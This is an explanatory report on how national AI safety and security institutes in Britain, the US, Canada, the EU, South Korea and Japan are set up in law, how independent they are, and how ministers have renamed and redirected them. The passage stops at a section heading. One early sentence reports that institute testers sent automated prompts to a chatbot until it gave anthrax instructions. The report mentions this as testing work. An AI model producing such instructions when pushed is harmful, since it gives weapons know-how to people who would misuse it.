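# Statutory footing and independence of national AI safety and security institutes

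## What the institutes are, and what independence from government means in law

An AI safety or security institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises the government that funds it. The British government announced the first one in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), it became the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada and South Korea, among other countries. Six such bodies cover the range of legal arrangements, from a minister's announcement to an act of the legislature: the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, the European Commission's AI Office, and the AI Safety Institutes of Japan and South Korea.

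The British and US institutes have both changed names. The British institute replaced "Safety" in its title with "Security" on 14 February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches President Trump's order that federal agencies use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

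The institutes' work is easiest to see at Britain's AI Security Institute. In 2026 The New York Times described how four of its experts sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. The institute passes such findings to the developer, who tries to fix the weakness. It also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants by its own account, and briefs ministers. In 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked it to publish a letter that had warned him of growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

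Only the European AI Office enforces rules on companies. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the British institute's founding policy paper, said the institute would not certify systems as "safe" or take part in decisions to release models. The US centre likewise works through voluntary agreements with developers.

### Independent of whom?

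When people ask whether an institute is independent, they usually mean independent of the companies whose models it tests. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, told The New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of the AI developer Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Independence from the companies is a real problem because the institute's access depends on their consent. The newspaper reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models, while the AI Security Institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but under either one a developer could withdraw what it has volunteered.

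Independence from the government that employs the staff is a separate matter, and it has had much less attention. That neglect is reasonable for most of what the institutes do now. If the British institute tests a model from Anthropic or Google, ministers want an early warning, a bad result embarrasses the company, and the government gains very little from false reassurance about somebody else's product. Closeness to ministers may even help, because it gives the institute a direct way to warn the prime minister about a dangerous model. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

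This has limits, since governments favour some companies over others. NIST, the centre's parent agency, lists the centre's tasks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include evaluating American and "adversary" systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad. A tester with both jobs has some reason to find fault with foreign models first. Critics quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. A company can therefore influence testers through the government, even if the testers have no ties to the company.

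The problem is much worse when an institute examines the government's own use of AI. A monitor of government AI power would track and report how a state acquires and uses AI in ways that could concentrate power. It might examine which agencies buy the strongest models and on what terms, or which decisions once needed the cooperation of many officials and now need only a few people and an AI system. A government institute doing this work would be examining its own employer, and any damaging finding would reflect badly on the people who set its budget. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) records that in July 2026 the British government made the Cabinet Office responsible for both the AI Security Institute and AI adoption across the Civil Service. If the institute now examined how the Civil Service uses AI, it would be examining work its own parent department is responsible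 for.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. That is a good reason to put a body that tests company models inside the state. A body that monitors the state needs the same secrets, which is a reason to put it inside too, but the officials who hold those secrets stand to lose from its scrutiny.

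Neither the British nor the American institute has taken on the task of monitoring government's own use of AI. In her foreword to the 2023 paper, the responsible minister, Michelle Donelan, warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". But the paper's four priorities for testing were dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the security of systems and loss of control, which concern what AI systems can do or cause, not who in government uses them. The list of tasks on the NIST page also omits government use. Meanwhile, the institutes have moved closer to the parts of the state that such a monitor would have to watch. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, saw the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for its own defence and security apparatus.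 The partnership does not prove this, but it does mean that the institute works alongside likely users of the technology.

### The legal vocabulary

A body has statutory footing when an act of the legislature provides for its existence and functions, so that only the legislature can abolish or change it. An executive creation is a body set up by a minister, a department or an executive order, and the same authority can rename, redirect or close it. The difference is smaller where the government controls the legislature. For example, a British prime minister with a solid majority in the House of Commons can usually persuade Parliament to repeal an act. But repeal still takes time and requires a public debate and vote, whereas the government can close an executive creation simply by announcing it.

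Legal personality is a body's capacity to own property, employ staff, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A unit without it cannot sue its department for documents, because in law the two are the same party. The department also employs the unit's staff. Legal personality often comes with a statutory footing, but the two are distinct. An executive agency, for instance, may rest on legislation and still have no legal personality. A state-owned company has full legal personality, but a minister may still be able to replace its board.

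An arm's-length body is a public body that is funded by government but runs outside a minister's daily control. British officials also use the term for executive agencies, although an executive agency "legally remains a part" of its department, according to the government's guidance page *Public bodies*. A body's official classification can also lag behind its actual status. *Public bodies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives the example of Defence Equipment and Support, which buys equipment for the armed forces. The organisation described itself as an executive agency as early as 2015, but the Cabinet Office classified it as one only in 2020, apparently without any major change in its finances or governance.

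Formal independence is independence as written in law: terms of office, removal rules, budget rules and reporting rights. Actual independence is how far a body in practice acts without following the government's wishes. Everyday language doesn't distinguish the two. The Associated Press called the US centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in a sentence reporting that, according to two anonymous former officials, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A division of a department has little formal independence from it, so any freedom the centre had was a matter of practice, and the reported request was enough to put that freedom in doubt. Conversely, an official whom no minister can dismiss may still defer to the people who will decide her next post.

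### The ladder of legal forms

Legal forms can be put in order by how far each stands from a minister. The rungs below use British terms and examples.

| Legal form | Example | Own legal personality | Source of money | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team in a department | AI Security Institute | No | The department's budget | The prime minister or a minister |
| Executive agency | Met Office | No | The department's budget | Usually a minister |
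| Body with its own statute | Environment Agency | Usually | A grant through the department, sometimes levies or charges | Parliament |
| Officer or body of the legislature | National Audit Office | Usually | Parliament directly | Parliament |

Becoming an executive agency is the first step towards independence from a department, and it gives a body only limited autonomy. The agency has its own management and clear targets, but according to the Cabinet Office's 2016 guidance, the *Public Bodies Handbook*, the department still sets policy and the minister still appoints the chief executive. Its staff remain civil servants.

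A body with its own statute gains more independence, though ministers keep a good deal of control. Ministers normally appoint the chair and all the non-executive members of a non-departmental public body, such as the Environment Agency, and the department usually sets its strategic framework. The statute may instead create a single post, which British officials call a statutory office holder. Britain also has non-ministerial departments, such as the tax authority, which have no minister of their own and usually have a separate budget. The Institute for Government finds that their independence from political oversight varies.

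The highest level of independence differs in kind from the others because the body is outside the government and answers to the legislature. Other countries have rough equivalents of these levels. In the US, the centre is a team within an agency within a department, while the Government Accountability Office belongs to Congress.

British guidance tends to place new bodies near the bottom of this ladder. The Cabinet Office tells departments to create new public bodies only as a last resort, and to choose the form by "the degree of freedom that body needs from ministerial control". This test is sensible for an agency that issues driving licences but flawed for a monitor of the government, since the department applying it would be among those monitored. The guidance does offer a way to avoid this problem, because it requires departments to ask whether the function belongs to Parliament before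 they consider any arm's-length form.

### Five levers

A government that dislikes a monitor's findings has five levers, and one may be enough.

A government can use the founding act, meaning whatever legal instrument created the body. Whoever controls that instrument can close the body, merge it or change its purpose. Burnham moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office as part of a reorganisation that also broke up the department where the institute had sat.

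A government can also influence an institute through its head, by choosing someone loyal, dismissing someone who is not, or leaving the post empty. The Associated Press reported that a new director of the US centre left within days in April 2026. The replacement resigned after a few months, and no permanent successor followed. The usual legal defence is for-cause removal, a rule that an office-holder can be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as misconduct or incapacity.

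A parent department can weaken a monitor by underfunding it, without ever criticising it. A ring-fenced budget is money that the law reserves for one body, so that its parent department cannot spend it on something else. Ring-fencing does not settle how much money the body gets in the first place.

A publication right is a legal power or duty to publish findings without the consent of the government they concern, so publication does not depend on a prime minister's goodwill. Burnham asked for the release of the letter about AI risks, but that letter concerned what companies were building. A prime minister would have more reason to withhold a letter about the government's own systems.

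Finally, a government can control a monitor through its work programme and its access to information. It can steer the monitor towards harmless subjects, or let it choose freely and then refuse it the contracts and records it needs to study them.

According to the Cabinet Office, British national statisticians use a partly similar list to decide whether government controls a body. They consider whether government has the right to appoint the people in charge or veto their appointment, whether its funding comes with control over how the money is spent, and whether it has a general right to run the body day to day. A body can therefore do well on this test and still have no right to publish or to see government documents.

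### Older watchdogs

Several established bodies have legal protection against some of these levers, and most of them watch governments.

- The UK National Audit Office audits government departments for Parliament and examines whether they spend public money well.
- The UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a serving or former senior judge who oversees how the intelligence agencies, police and other authorities use surveillance powers.
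- The UK Intelligence and Security Committee consists of members of both Houses of Parliament and oversees the intelligence agencies, including their secret work.
- The US Government Accountability Office audits and investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress.
- US inspectors general work inside federal departments and agencies, where they investigate waste, fraud and abuse.
- The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether counter-terrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties.
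- The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau polices financial companies rather than the government, but Congress gave it an unusual source of money outside the yearly budget process.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data and, under the EU's AI Act, supervises their use of AI systems.

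## Institutes set up by ministers or officials: the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada

The British, American and Canadian institutes have no statute of their own, so they lack the protection against ministers that these older watchdogs have. Ministers or officials set up all three inside larger government bodies. Their legal positions are nearly the same, but the three governments have used their freedom to rename and redirect the institutes in very different ways.

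| | United Kingdom | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Prime minister's announcement, November 2023 | Biden administration's announcement, November 2023 | Government announcement, November 2024 |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; Cabinet Office since July 2026 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
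| Own legal personality | No | No | No |
| Employer of the staff | The parent department | NIST | The department, for the central office; partner bodies employ their own researchers |
| Who can rename, re-task or close it | The prime minister or the responsible minister | The president or the commerce secretary | The cabinet or the responsible minister |

### From taskforce to institute in Britain

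The government created the British institute and renamed it three times without a vote in Parliament. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team set up to study the large AI models on which many other products run. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

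The institute's closest equivalent to a founding charter is a policy paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in 2023. Because the paper sets out the government's intentions and is not law, a later minister can depart from it without asking Parliament to change legislation.

Until July 2026 the institute was a research organisation within that department and legally part of it. The department employed its staff, signed its contracts and would have answered any lawsuit over its work. The Cabinet Office has since taken over that role, and the transfer shows how easily the institute can be moved. The government normally needs a formal order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 to transfer a task that an act of Parliament has given to a particular minister. No act had given the institute any tasks, so the prime minister could move it without such an order.

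Closing the institute would be about as simple, because the government would not need Parliament's agreement. It would still have to honour its contracts and its obligations to the staff, whom it could redeploy elsewhere in the Civil Service.

### How a minister changed the British remit

The renaming of the UK institute is the clearest example of what a minister can do to such a body. Peter Kyle, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

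This was narrower than the remit Sunak had announced. In 2023 he promised to explore every kind of risk, beginning with "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (McKeon, 2025). Just before the change, according to McKeon, the institute's remit still covered AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous and the effectiveness of safety measures.

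Kyle added work as easily as he removed it. He gave the institute a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, and one of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. The department expected the institute to help "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". That goal is awkward for any tester, since some findings ought to reduce confidence. It would be more awkward for a body that monitored the government's AI power, because it might find that a ministry had taken up AI too quickly or for the wrong purpose.

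Kyle informed Parliament on 24 February, ten days after the speech, in a written ministerial statement, which a minister places on the parliamentary record without a vote by members. He wrote, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The House of Lords received the same text that day. No further legal step was necessary.

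Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change", and he told Parliament that the new name better matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that its focus had been on security from the start. That may well have been true of its daily research, but Sunak had announced a broader remit, and the 2023 policy paper had listed societal impacts among the priorities for testing.

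Outsiders have no legal text that would settle the disagreement. As the minister, Kyle decided both what the remit was and whether he had changed it. If an act had listed bias among the institute's functions, he would have needed an amending act or a power from Parliament to remove it, and members could have made him explain the decision first. Had the act left bias out from the start, critics would have had no grounds for saying that he had dropped it.

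In response to concerns about the missing subjects, Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias and discrimination "in other places", including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of tackling them. This division of labour is reasonable when the concern is a company's product, but it would be a poor answer if the concern were, for example, a welfare department that used AI to pick out claimants for investigation. Ministers could then move the subject from a unit that publishes awkward findings to one that mostly gives grants, and defend the move as administrative tidying.

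### The American centre borrows its parent's legal basis

The US centre's parent agency, NIST, has a much firmer legal basis than the centre itself. Congress created it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks and is widely credited with setting American standards for data encryption (The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). Federal law sets out its functions and its name, which Congress changed to NIST by an act in 1988. The executive branch, by contrast, has renamed the AI centre twice in about sixteen months without a vote in Congress.

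FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the centre "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". An authorisation is a law that sets up a body or programme and defines what it may do, whereas an appropriation provides money. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would authorise the centre, but its sponsors had not introduced it when FedScoop wrote.

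The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page. The page also lists a first director in February 2024 and agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI that August, so FedScoop's founding date of late 2024 is too late.

President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety a few days before the announcement. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, but the institute continued to operate. Its existence therefore seems to have depended less on the order than on the commerce secretary's general power to organise the department and on NIST's broad functions in measurement and standards. Those functions allow NIST to test AI systems but do not require it to keep a separate centre for that work.

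A NIST centre is not a legal entity separate from the federal government, and NIST employs its staff. NIST can also fill a vacancy in a centre's leadership with one of its own officials. When Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI in July 2026, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

### Two American renamings

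The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, carried out the first renaming on 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a plan for a different name that kept the word "safety". Axios also reported that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

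The legal instrument was a press statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, in which Lutnick announced plans to "reform" the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre stayed inside NIST, and the statement did not refer to a new law, although NIST later wrote that Lutnick had "re-established" the body, which could suggest a new legal foundation.

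Lutnick changed the institute's purpose. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The new centre was to be the industry's main point of contact in government. It would focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess how widely people were adopting foreign AI systems.

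The new directions eventually changed the centre's agreements with companies. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before their release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. The government could not rewrite such agreements alone, but they did not protect the centre's work from the change in priorities, because the companies agreed to new terms. The companies had little reason to refuse a government whose goodwill they wanted and whose new priorities were friendlier to them.

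At the end of May 2026, NIST also dropped "Safety" and "Institute" from the name of a companion body, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it had launched in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. NIST said the group had "newly expanded goals", including AI innovation and adoption, and that the change would help it carry out the president's action plan.

The centre's second renaming is less well documented. Trump signed his "Super Intelligence" order, which also prescribes the short form "SI", on 29 September 2026. The order's full text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not contain the centre's name. The next day NIST revised its general page on AI, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using the name Center for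 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST or the Commerce Department most likely renamed the centre in those two weeks to comply with the order, apparently without a public statement like Lutnick's.

In the second American renaming, NIST kept Lutnick's list of tasks almost word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI" and a few references to a NIST laboratory with "NIST staff". Both renamings were made in much the same way legally, but only the first redirected the centre, so a new name is weak evidence of a new remit.

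Trump could change the centre's name on his own authority, but he needs Congress to change a definition in statute. His order covers websites, reports, policy papers and other "non-statutory documents", and only as far as the law permits, so the term "artificial intelligence" stays wherever Congress has written it into an act. The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence to explain what "Super Intelligence" means, and it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider.

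### Why "independent division" is misleading

CNA described the centre as "a Commerce Department unit", which is more accurate than the Associated Press' phrase "independent division". Nothing in the centre's legal status makes it independent. In American usage, an independent agency normally sits outside the cabinet departments, often under a board whose members the president cannot freely dismiss.

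The confusion may come from how officials use the word "independent". When the centre announced its company agreements in May 2026, its director at the time, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. He presumably meant testing by someone other than the developer, but a reader could easily think he meant independence from the White House, which the centre does not have. By October the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and no law on the centre's structure prevented this.

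### Canada's office and its two partners

Canada's government promised an institute in its 2024 budget and announced its establishment that November, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing to help a minister answer questions in Parliament. The institute's office in the department coordinates policy and handles relations with other countries. Most of the institute's research runs through two outside partners, each under a separate instrument.

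The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has no legal personality. For example, it lists a memorandum with Australia on AI safety among its international work, but the parties are the two countries' industry departments. The Canadian signatory appears as the Department of Industry, which is still the department's name in statute, although governments have long used a newer one in public.

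The first partner is CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research charity. It manages research that investigators propose themselves, under a contribution agreement with the government. In Canadian federal practice, the recipient of a contribution must spend the money on agreed purposes and account for it, and the government may audit the spending. Such an agreement requires CIFAR to run the programme and the government to pay while CIFAR meets the conditions and Parliament provides the funds, but it does not require the government to keep an AI safety institute. It normally ends when its term runs out, or earlier if one party uses a termination clause, for example after a default or a cut in funding.

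The second partner is the National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, which carries out projects that the government chooses. It does so under a memorandum of understanding. Between two parts of the same government, this usually records who will do what and creates no rights that a court would enforce. The memorandum lasts as long as both sides want it to, and a minister who loses interest can stop sending projects long before it formally ends. The summaries of both arrangements in officials' published briefings for ministers include no end dates. The institute's initial funding covers five years.

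The Canadian AI Safety Institute has a weaker legal footing than the two partners it connects. CIFAR is a separate organisation, and the National Research Council has its own act of Parliament. If the cabinet closed the institute, both partners would continue to exist.

This arrangement gives some researchers more distance from ministers than a laboratory inside a department could. By late 2025 CIFAR's programme had funded ten smaller projects and two longer ones, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). One of the longer projects concerns fake content in the Canadian justice system, and the other is meant to reduce bias against speakers of minority dialects. The second subject is close to one that Kyle had removed from the British institute's focus nine months before the Canadian project was launched. A Canadian minister who wanted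 to stop the dialect project could not reassign its staff, because they do not work for the department, but could let its funding run out.

The National Research Council's projects are less independent of government than CIFAR's. The council had begun 13 by the time of the 2025 briefing, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of AI agents that act on their own. The government planned in 2024 for this work to address "direct government priorities", so the council would study how the government itself uses AI only if ministers made that a priority. A researcher could propose such a study through CIFAR, but a research grant does not give its holder the right to see official contracts or records.

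Unlike Britain and the United States, Canada has not renamed its institute, and in July 2026 the department was still leading it. The minister responsible for it did change. The 2024 briefing was for François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, and the 2025 one was for Evan Solomon, who held the new post of minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. The 2025 briefing described public trust in AI as "essential for successful AI adoption and innovation", which is close to the reasoning of Kyle's department in Britain. An institute can acquire a new political purpose in this way while keeping the same name, budget and formal structure.

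### Survival without a statute

All three institutes have survived a change of leader. Sunak lost office in 2024, and Biden and Justin Trudeau, who was Canada's prime minister when its institute began, left in 2025. Donald Trump kept the US institute even though he had campaigned against Biden's AI policy. An institute set up by ministers or officials can evidently last if later governments find it useful.

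There is also a good argument for setting up a testing body this way. Britain had a working team within months of deciding to create one. An act drafted in 2023 might have tied the institute to that year's concerns, and ministers would have needed parliamentary time to amend it whenever the technology changed. For a body that tests companies' products, being able to start work on cyber attacks or AI agents at short notice may well be worth the risk of political interference.

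But the institutes survived because powerful people wanted what they produced. At least some companies wanted it too. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A body that monitored the government's AI power could not count on support from ministers or from the AI companies that sell to the state.

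## Institutes with some basis in legislation: the European Union, Japan and South Korea

The European Union, South Korea and Japan have each passed a general law on AI, but the texts of these laws give little reason to think the three institutes are safer from political interference than the British, American and Canadian ones. The EU's act mentions its AI Office many times but defines it as part of the European Commission. South Korea's act has an article on the AI Safety Institute, but it lets the minister decide whether to run one. Japan's act does not mention the Japanese institute.

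### The AI Office is a part of the Commission

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes legislation, enforces some of it directly, and divides its staff into directorates-general, which correspond roughly to ministries. The AI Office belongs to the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT).

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) established the Office. The Commission adopted it without a vote in the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The AI Act was still a draft, but the Commission wanted to start preparing for it, so it brought the Decision into force that February and reserved the option of revising it once the Act had passed.

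Article 1 of the Decision places the AI Office within DG CNECT's administrative structure. Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the Office works according to the Commission's internal processes and is subject to DG CNECT's annual management plan, which sets out what the directorate-general intends to deliver in the coming year. The Office therefore has no legal right to its own work programme, since its priorities form part of a plan for which DG CNECT's director-general is responsible.

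The AI Office has less autonomy than its name suggests. The Commission specified in a footnote that it is not a "European Office" under the EU's Financial Regulation, a category for Commission bodies that carry out specific tasks across departments. The best-known body in that category is OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, whose cases include suspected misconduct by the Commission's own staff. OLAF is formally a Commission department with no legal personality, but an EU regulation forbids its director-general to take instructions from the Commission on investigations and allows the director-general to take the Commission to court over a measure that threatens this independence. The EU could have protected the AI Office in a similar way without setting up a separate agency.

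The Decision also gives the Office two jobs that can conflict. The Office investigates possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose AI models and helps prepare the Commission's decisions about them. It must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and help other Commission departments use AI in their policy areas. If the Office examined the Commission's use of AI, it could end up reviewing projects it had encouraged. The AI Act largely avoids this conflict by making the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for AI systems that EU institutions use.

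### How the AI Act defines the Office

Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, as set out in the January Decision, and provides that every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. A company that deals with the AI Office is therefore legally dealing with the Commission.

Article 64, titled "AI Office", has two short paragraphs. The first requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise and capabilities in AI through the Office, and the second requires member states to make the Office's tasks easier. The article has no rules on the Office's head, budget or right to publish, and it doesn't establish the Office, since the Commission had already done so.

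Article 88 matters more for the Office's security. It gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office. However, this requirement is "without prejudice" to the Commission's power to organise itself, so the Commission could probably move the Office to another directorate-general, or split it in two, by amending its own Decision.

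It is less clear whether the Commission could abolish the Office outright. Articles 64 and 88 both assume that an AI Office exists, so the Commission would have trouble complying with them if it closed the Office without replacing it. It could avoid this problem by giving the Office's name and work to another unit. The unit itself therefore has very little statutory footing, but the Commission cannot drop the enforcement tasks, because only Parliament and the Council can change the Act.

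A basis in legislation still gives some protection. Peter Kyle was able to drop bias as a focus of the British institute in a speech, but no European commissioner could cancel the rules on general-purpose models that way. A commissioner could perhaps enforce them slowly or selectively, but the duties would remain in the AI Act for a later Commission to enforce.

### The independent office that Parliament wanted

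In the negotiating position it adopted on 14 June 2023, the European Parliament had instead asked for the AI Office to be an independent body of the Union, with its own legal personality, a seat in Brussels and adequate money and staff. A management board would have directed the office, with a representative of each member state's supervisory authority and the Commission holding one of about thirty seats.

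The office Parliament proposed would have been more independent than the one in the final law, but less powerful. It would mainly have advised and coordinated national authorities, whereas the present Office helps to enforce the rules on the most powerful models directly.

EU case law offers one reason why these two might conflict. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited the transfer of wide discretionary powers to bodies that the Treaties did not create. The Court has since relaxed this limit, notably in a 2014 case about the EU's financial markets agency, but an independent AI regulator with broad powers to fine companies could still have faced a legal challenge. The Commission avoids this problem because the Treaties give it executive powers. The argument barely applies to an independent monitor of government AI power, which would investigate and report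 but not fine anybody.

### Treaty protection stops at the Commission's door

A supporter of the present arrangement could answer that the Commission is independent. The Treaty on European Union requires this and forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids member states to try to influence them. If the French or German government wanted the AI Office to treat a company from its own country leniently, these rules would give the Commission good legal grounds to refuse.

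The Commission's independence does not protect the AI Office from the Commission itself. The Treaty on European Union lets the Commission's president decide its internal organisation. The Staff Regulations, which govern the employment of EU officials, forbid them to take instructions from anyone outside their institution, but their superiors inside it can still instruct them. A member of the AI Office whose report embarrassed the Commission could not rely on the Commission's independence in a dispute with her own director-general.

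The difference is easy to overlook because the EU has no government in the ordinary sense. The Commission can look like a neutral referee to companies and member states, but if a body monitored how the EU's executive uses AI, the Commission would be the government being monitored.

### The EU asks more of its member states

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to set up or designate authorities to apply the Act, and to give them enough money, staff and technical equipment. These authorities must exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias. The Act does not require the Commission to guarantee the AI Office similar independence or resources.

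However, Article 70 sets no fixed terms of office and no rule on dismissal, and a member state may choose an existing regulator with close links to a ministry. How independent an authority is will therefore depend on national law and on how strictly the Commission and the courts interpret the word "independently".

The Act has stricter rules on who supervises high-risk AI used by the police, border services and courts. Article 74(8) requires these supervisors to be data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same legal conditions. The conditions include complete independence and freedom from outside instructions, and a member can lose office early only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the requirements of the post.

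The Court of Justice has interpreted "complete independence" strictly in data protection cases. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because state governments could supervise the authorities that oversaw data protection in private companies. The Court found that the risk of political influence was enough, even without proof of interference, partly because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please its supervisors. The AI Office would clearly fail to meet that standard.

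EU law therefore already contains a model for a watchdog over the state's use of AI, but it operates at member-state level and covers only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security.

### South Korea's minister may run an institute

South Korea's Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence, also known in English as the AI Basic Act, has an article on the country's AI Safety Institute itself rather than its parent body. The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Lee (2026) notes in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* that the government had already set up the institute in November 2024.

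Under Article 12 of South Korea's framework act on AI, the science minister "may" operate the institute but is not obliged to. The Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a summary of the original act on a Vietnamese government website, also uses "may", both for the institute and for the government's financial support. English-language accounts tend to make the institute sound more secure than it is. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by an American technology think tank, says that Article 12 "establishes" the institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT. The introduction to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, uses the same verb.

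Because of this word, a minister could stop running the institute without asking the National Assembly to change the law. A court case to keep it open would be hard to win, since the minister would have broken no duty. If the law required the minister to run the institute, the minister could still underfund it or choose its subjects, but could not simply close it.

Article 12 is still of some use to the institute. It lists the institute's tasks, including analysing risks, studying ways to evaluate AI systems, researching policy and standards, and cooperating with other countries. A minister who wanted to give the institute a different purpose, such as export promotion, would have to explain how that fitted the list. The article also makes the institute easier to defend in budget negotiations because officials can point to the Assembly's approval of its purpose, whereas the British institute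 has no such text.

The National Assembly amended the act before it came into force, and the government promulgated the changes on 20 January 2026. The changes do not seem to affect the safety institute, since Article 12 has the same heading in the tables of contents of the original act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025) and the amended one (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The Korean news site Digital Today reports that the amendment created a legal basis for an "AI institute", but this most likely refers to two new articles, 22-2 and 22-3, on AI research institutes and institutions for securing AI technology, rather than to the safety institute.

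Other parts of the amendment deal more directly with the state's own use of AI. State institutions must now give priority consideration to AI products and services when buying what they need for their work. If such a purchase causes a loss, the responsible officials must compensate their institution only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Digital Today reported that the purchasing rules would take effect six months after promulgation, which means July 2026.

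The change is sensible in one respect, since an official who fears personal liability may reject a useful system simply because it is new. But it also removes one reason for caution, and the Assembly did not compensate by having the safety institute examine what the state buys. The act does cover some government uses of AI. In CSET's translation, "high-impact" AI includes systems used in public decisions that affect citizens, such as checks on their qualifications. However, under the draft implementing rules that Lee describes, the science ministry, which also promotes the AI industry, decides which systems count as high-impact.

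### Inside a Korean research laboratory

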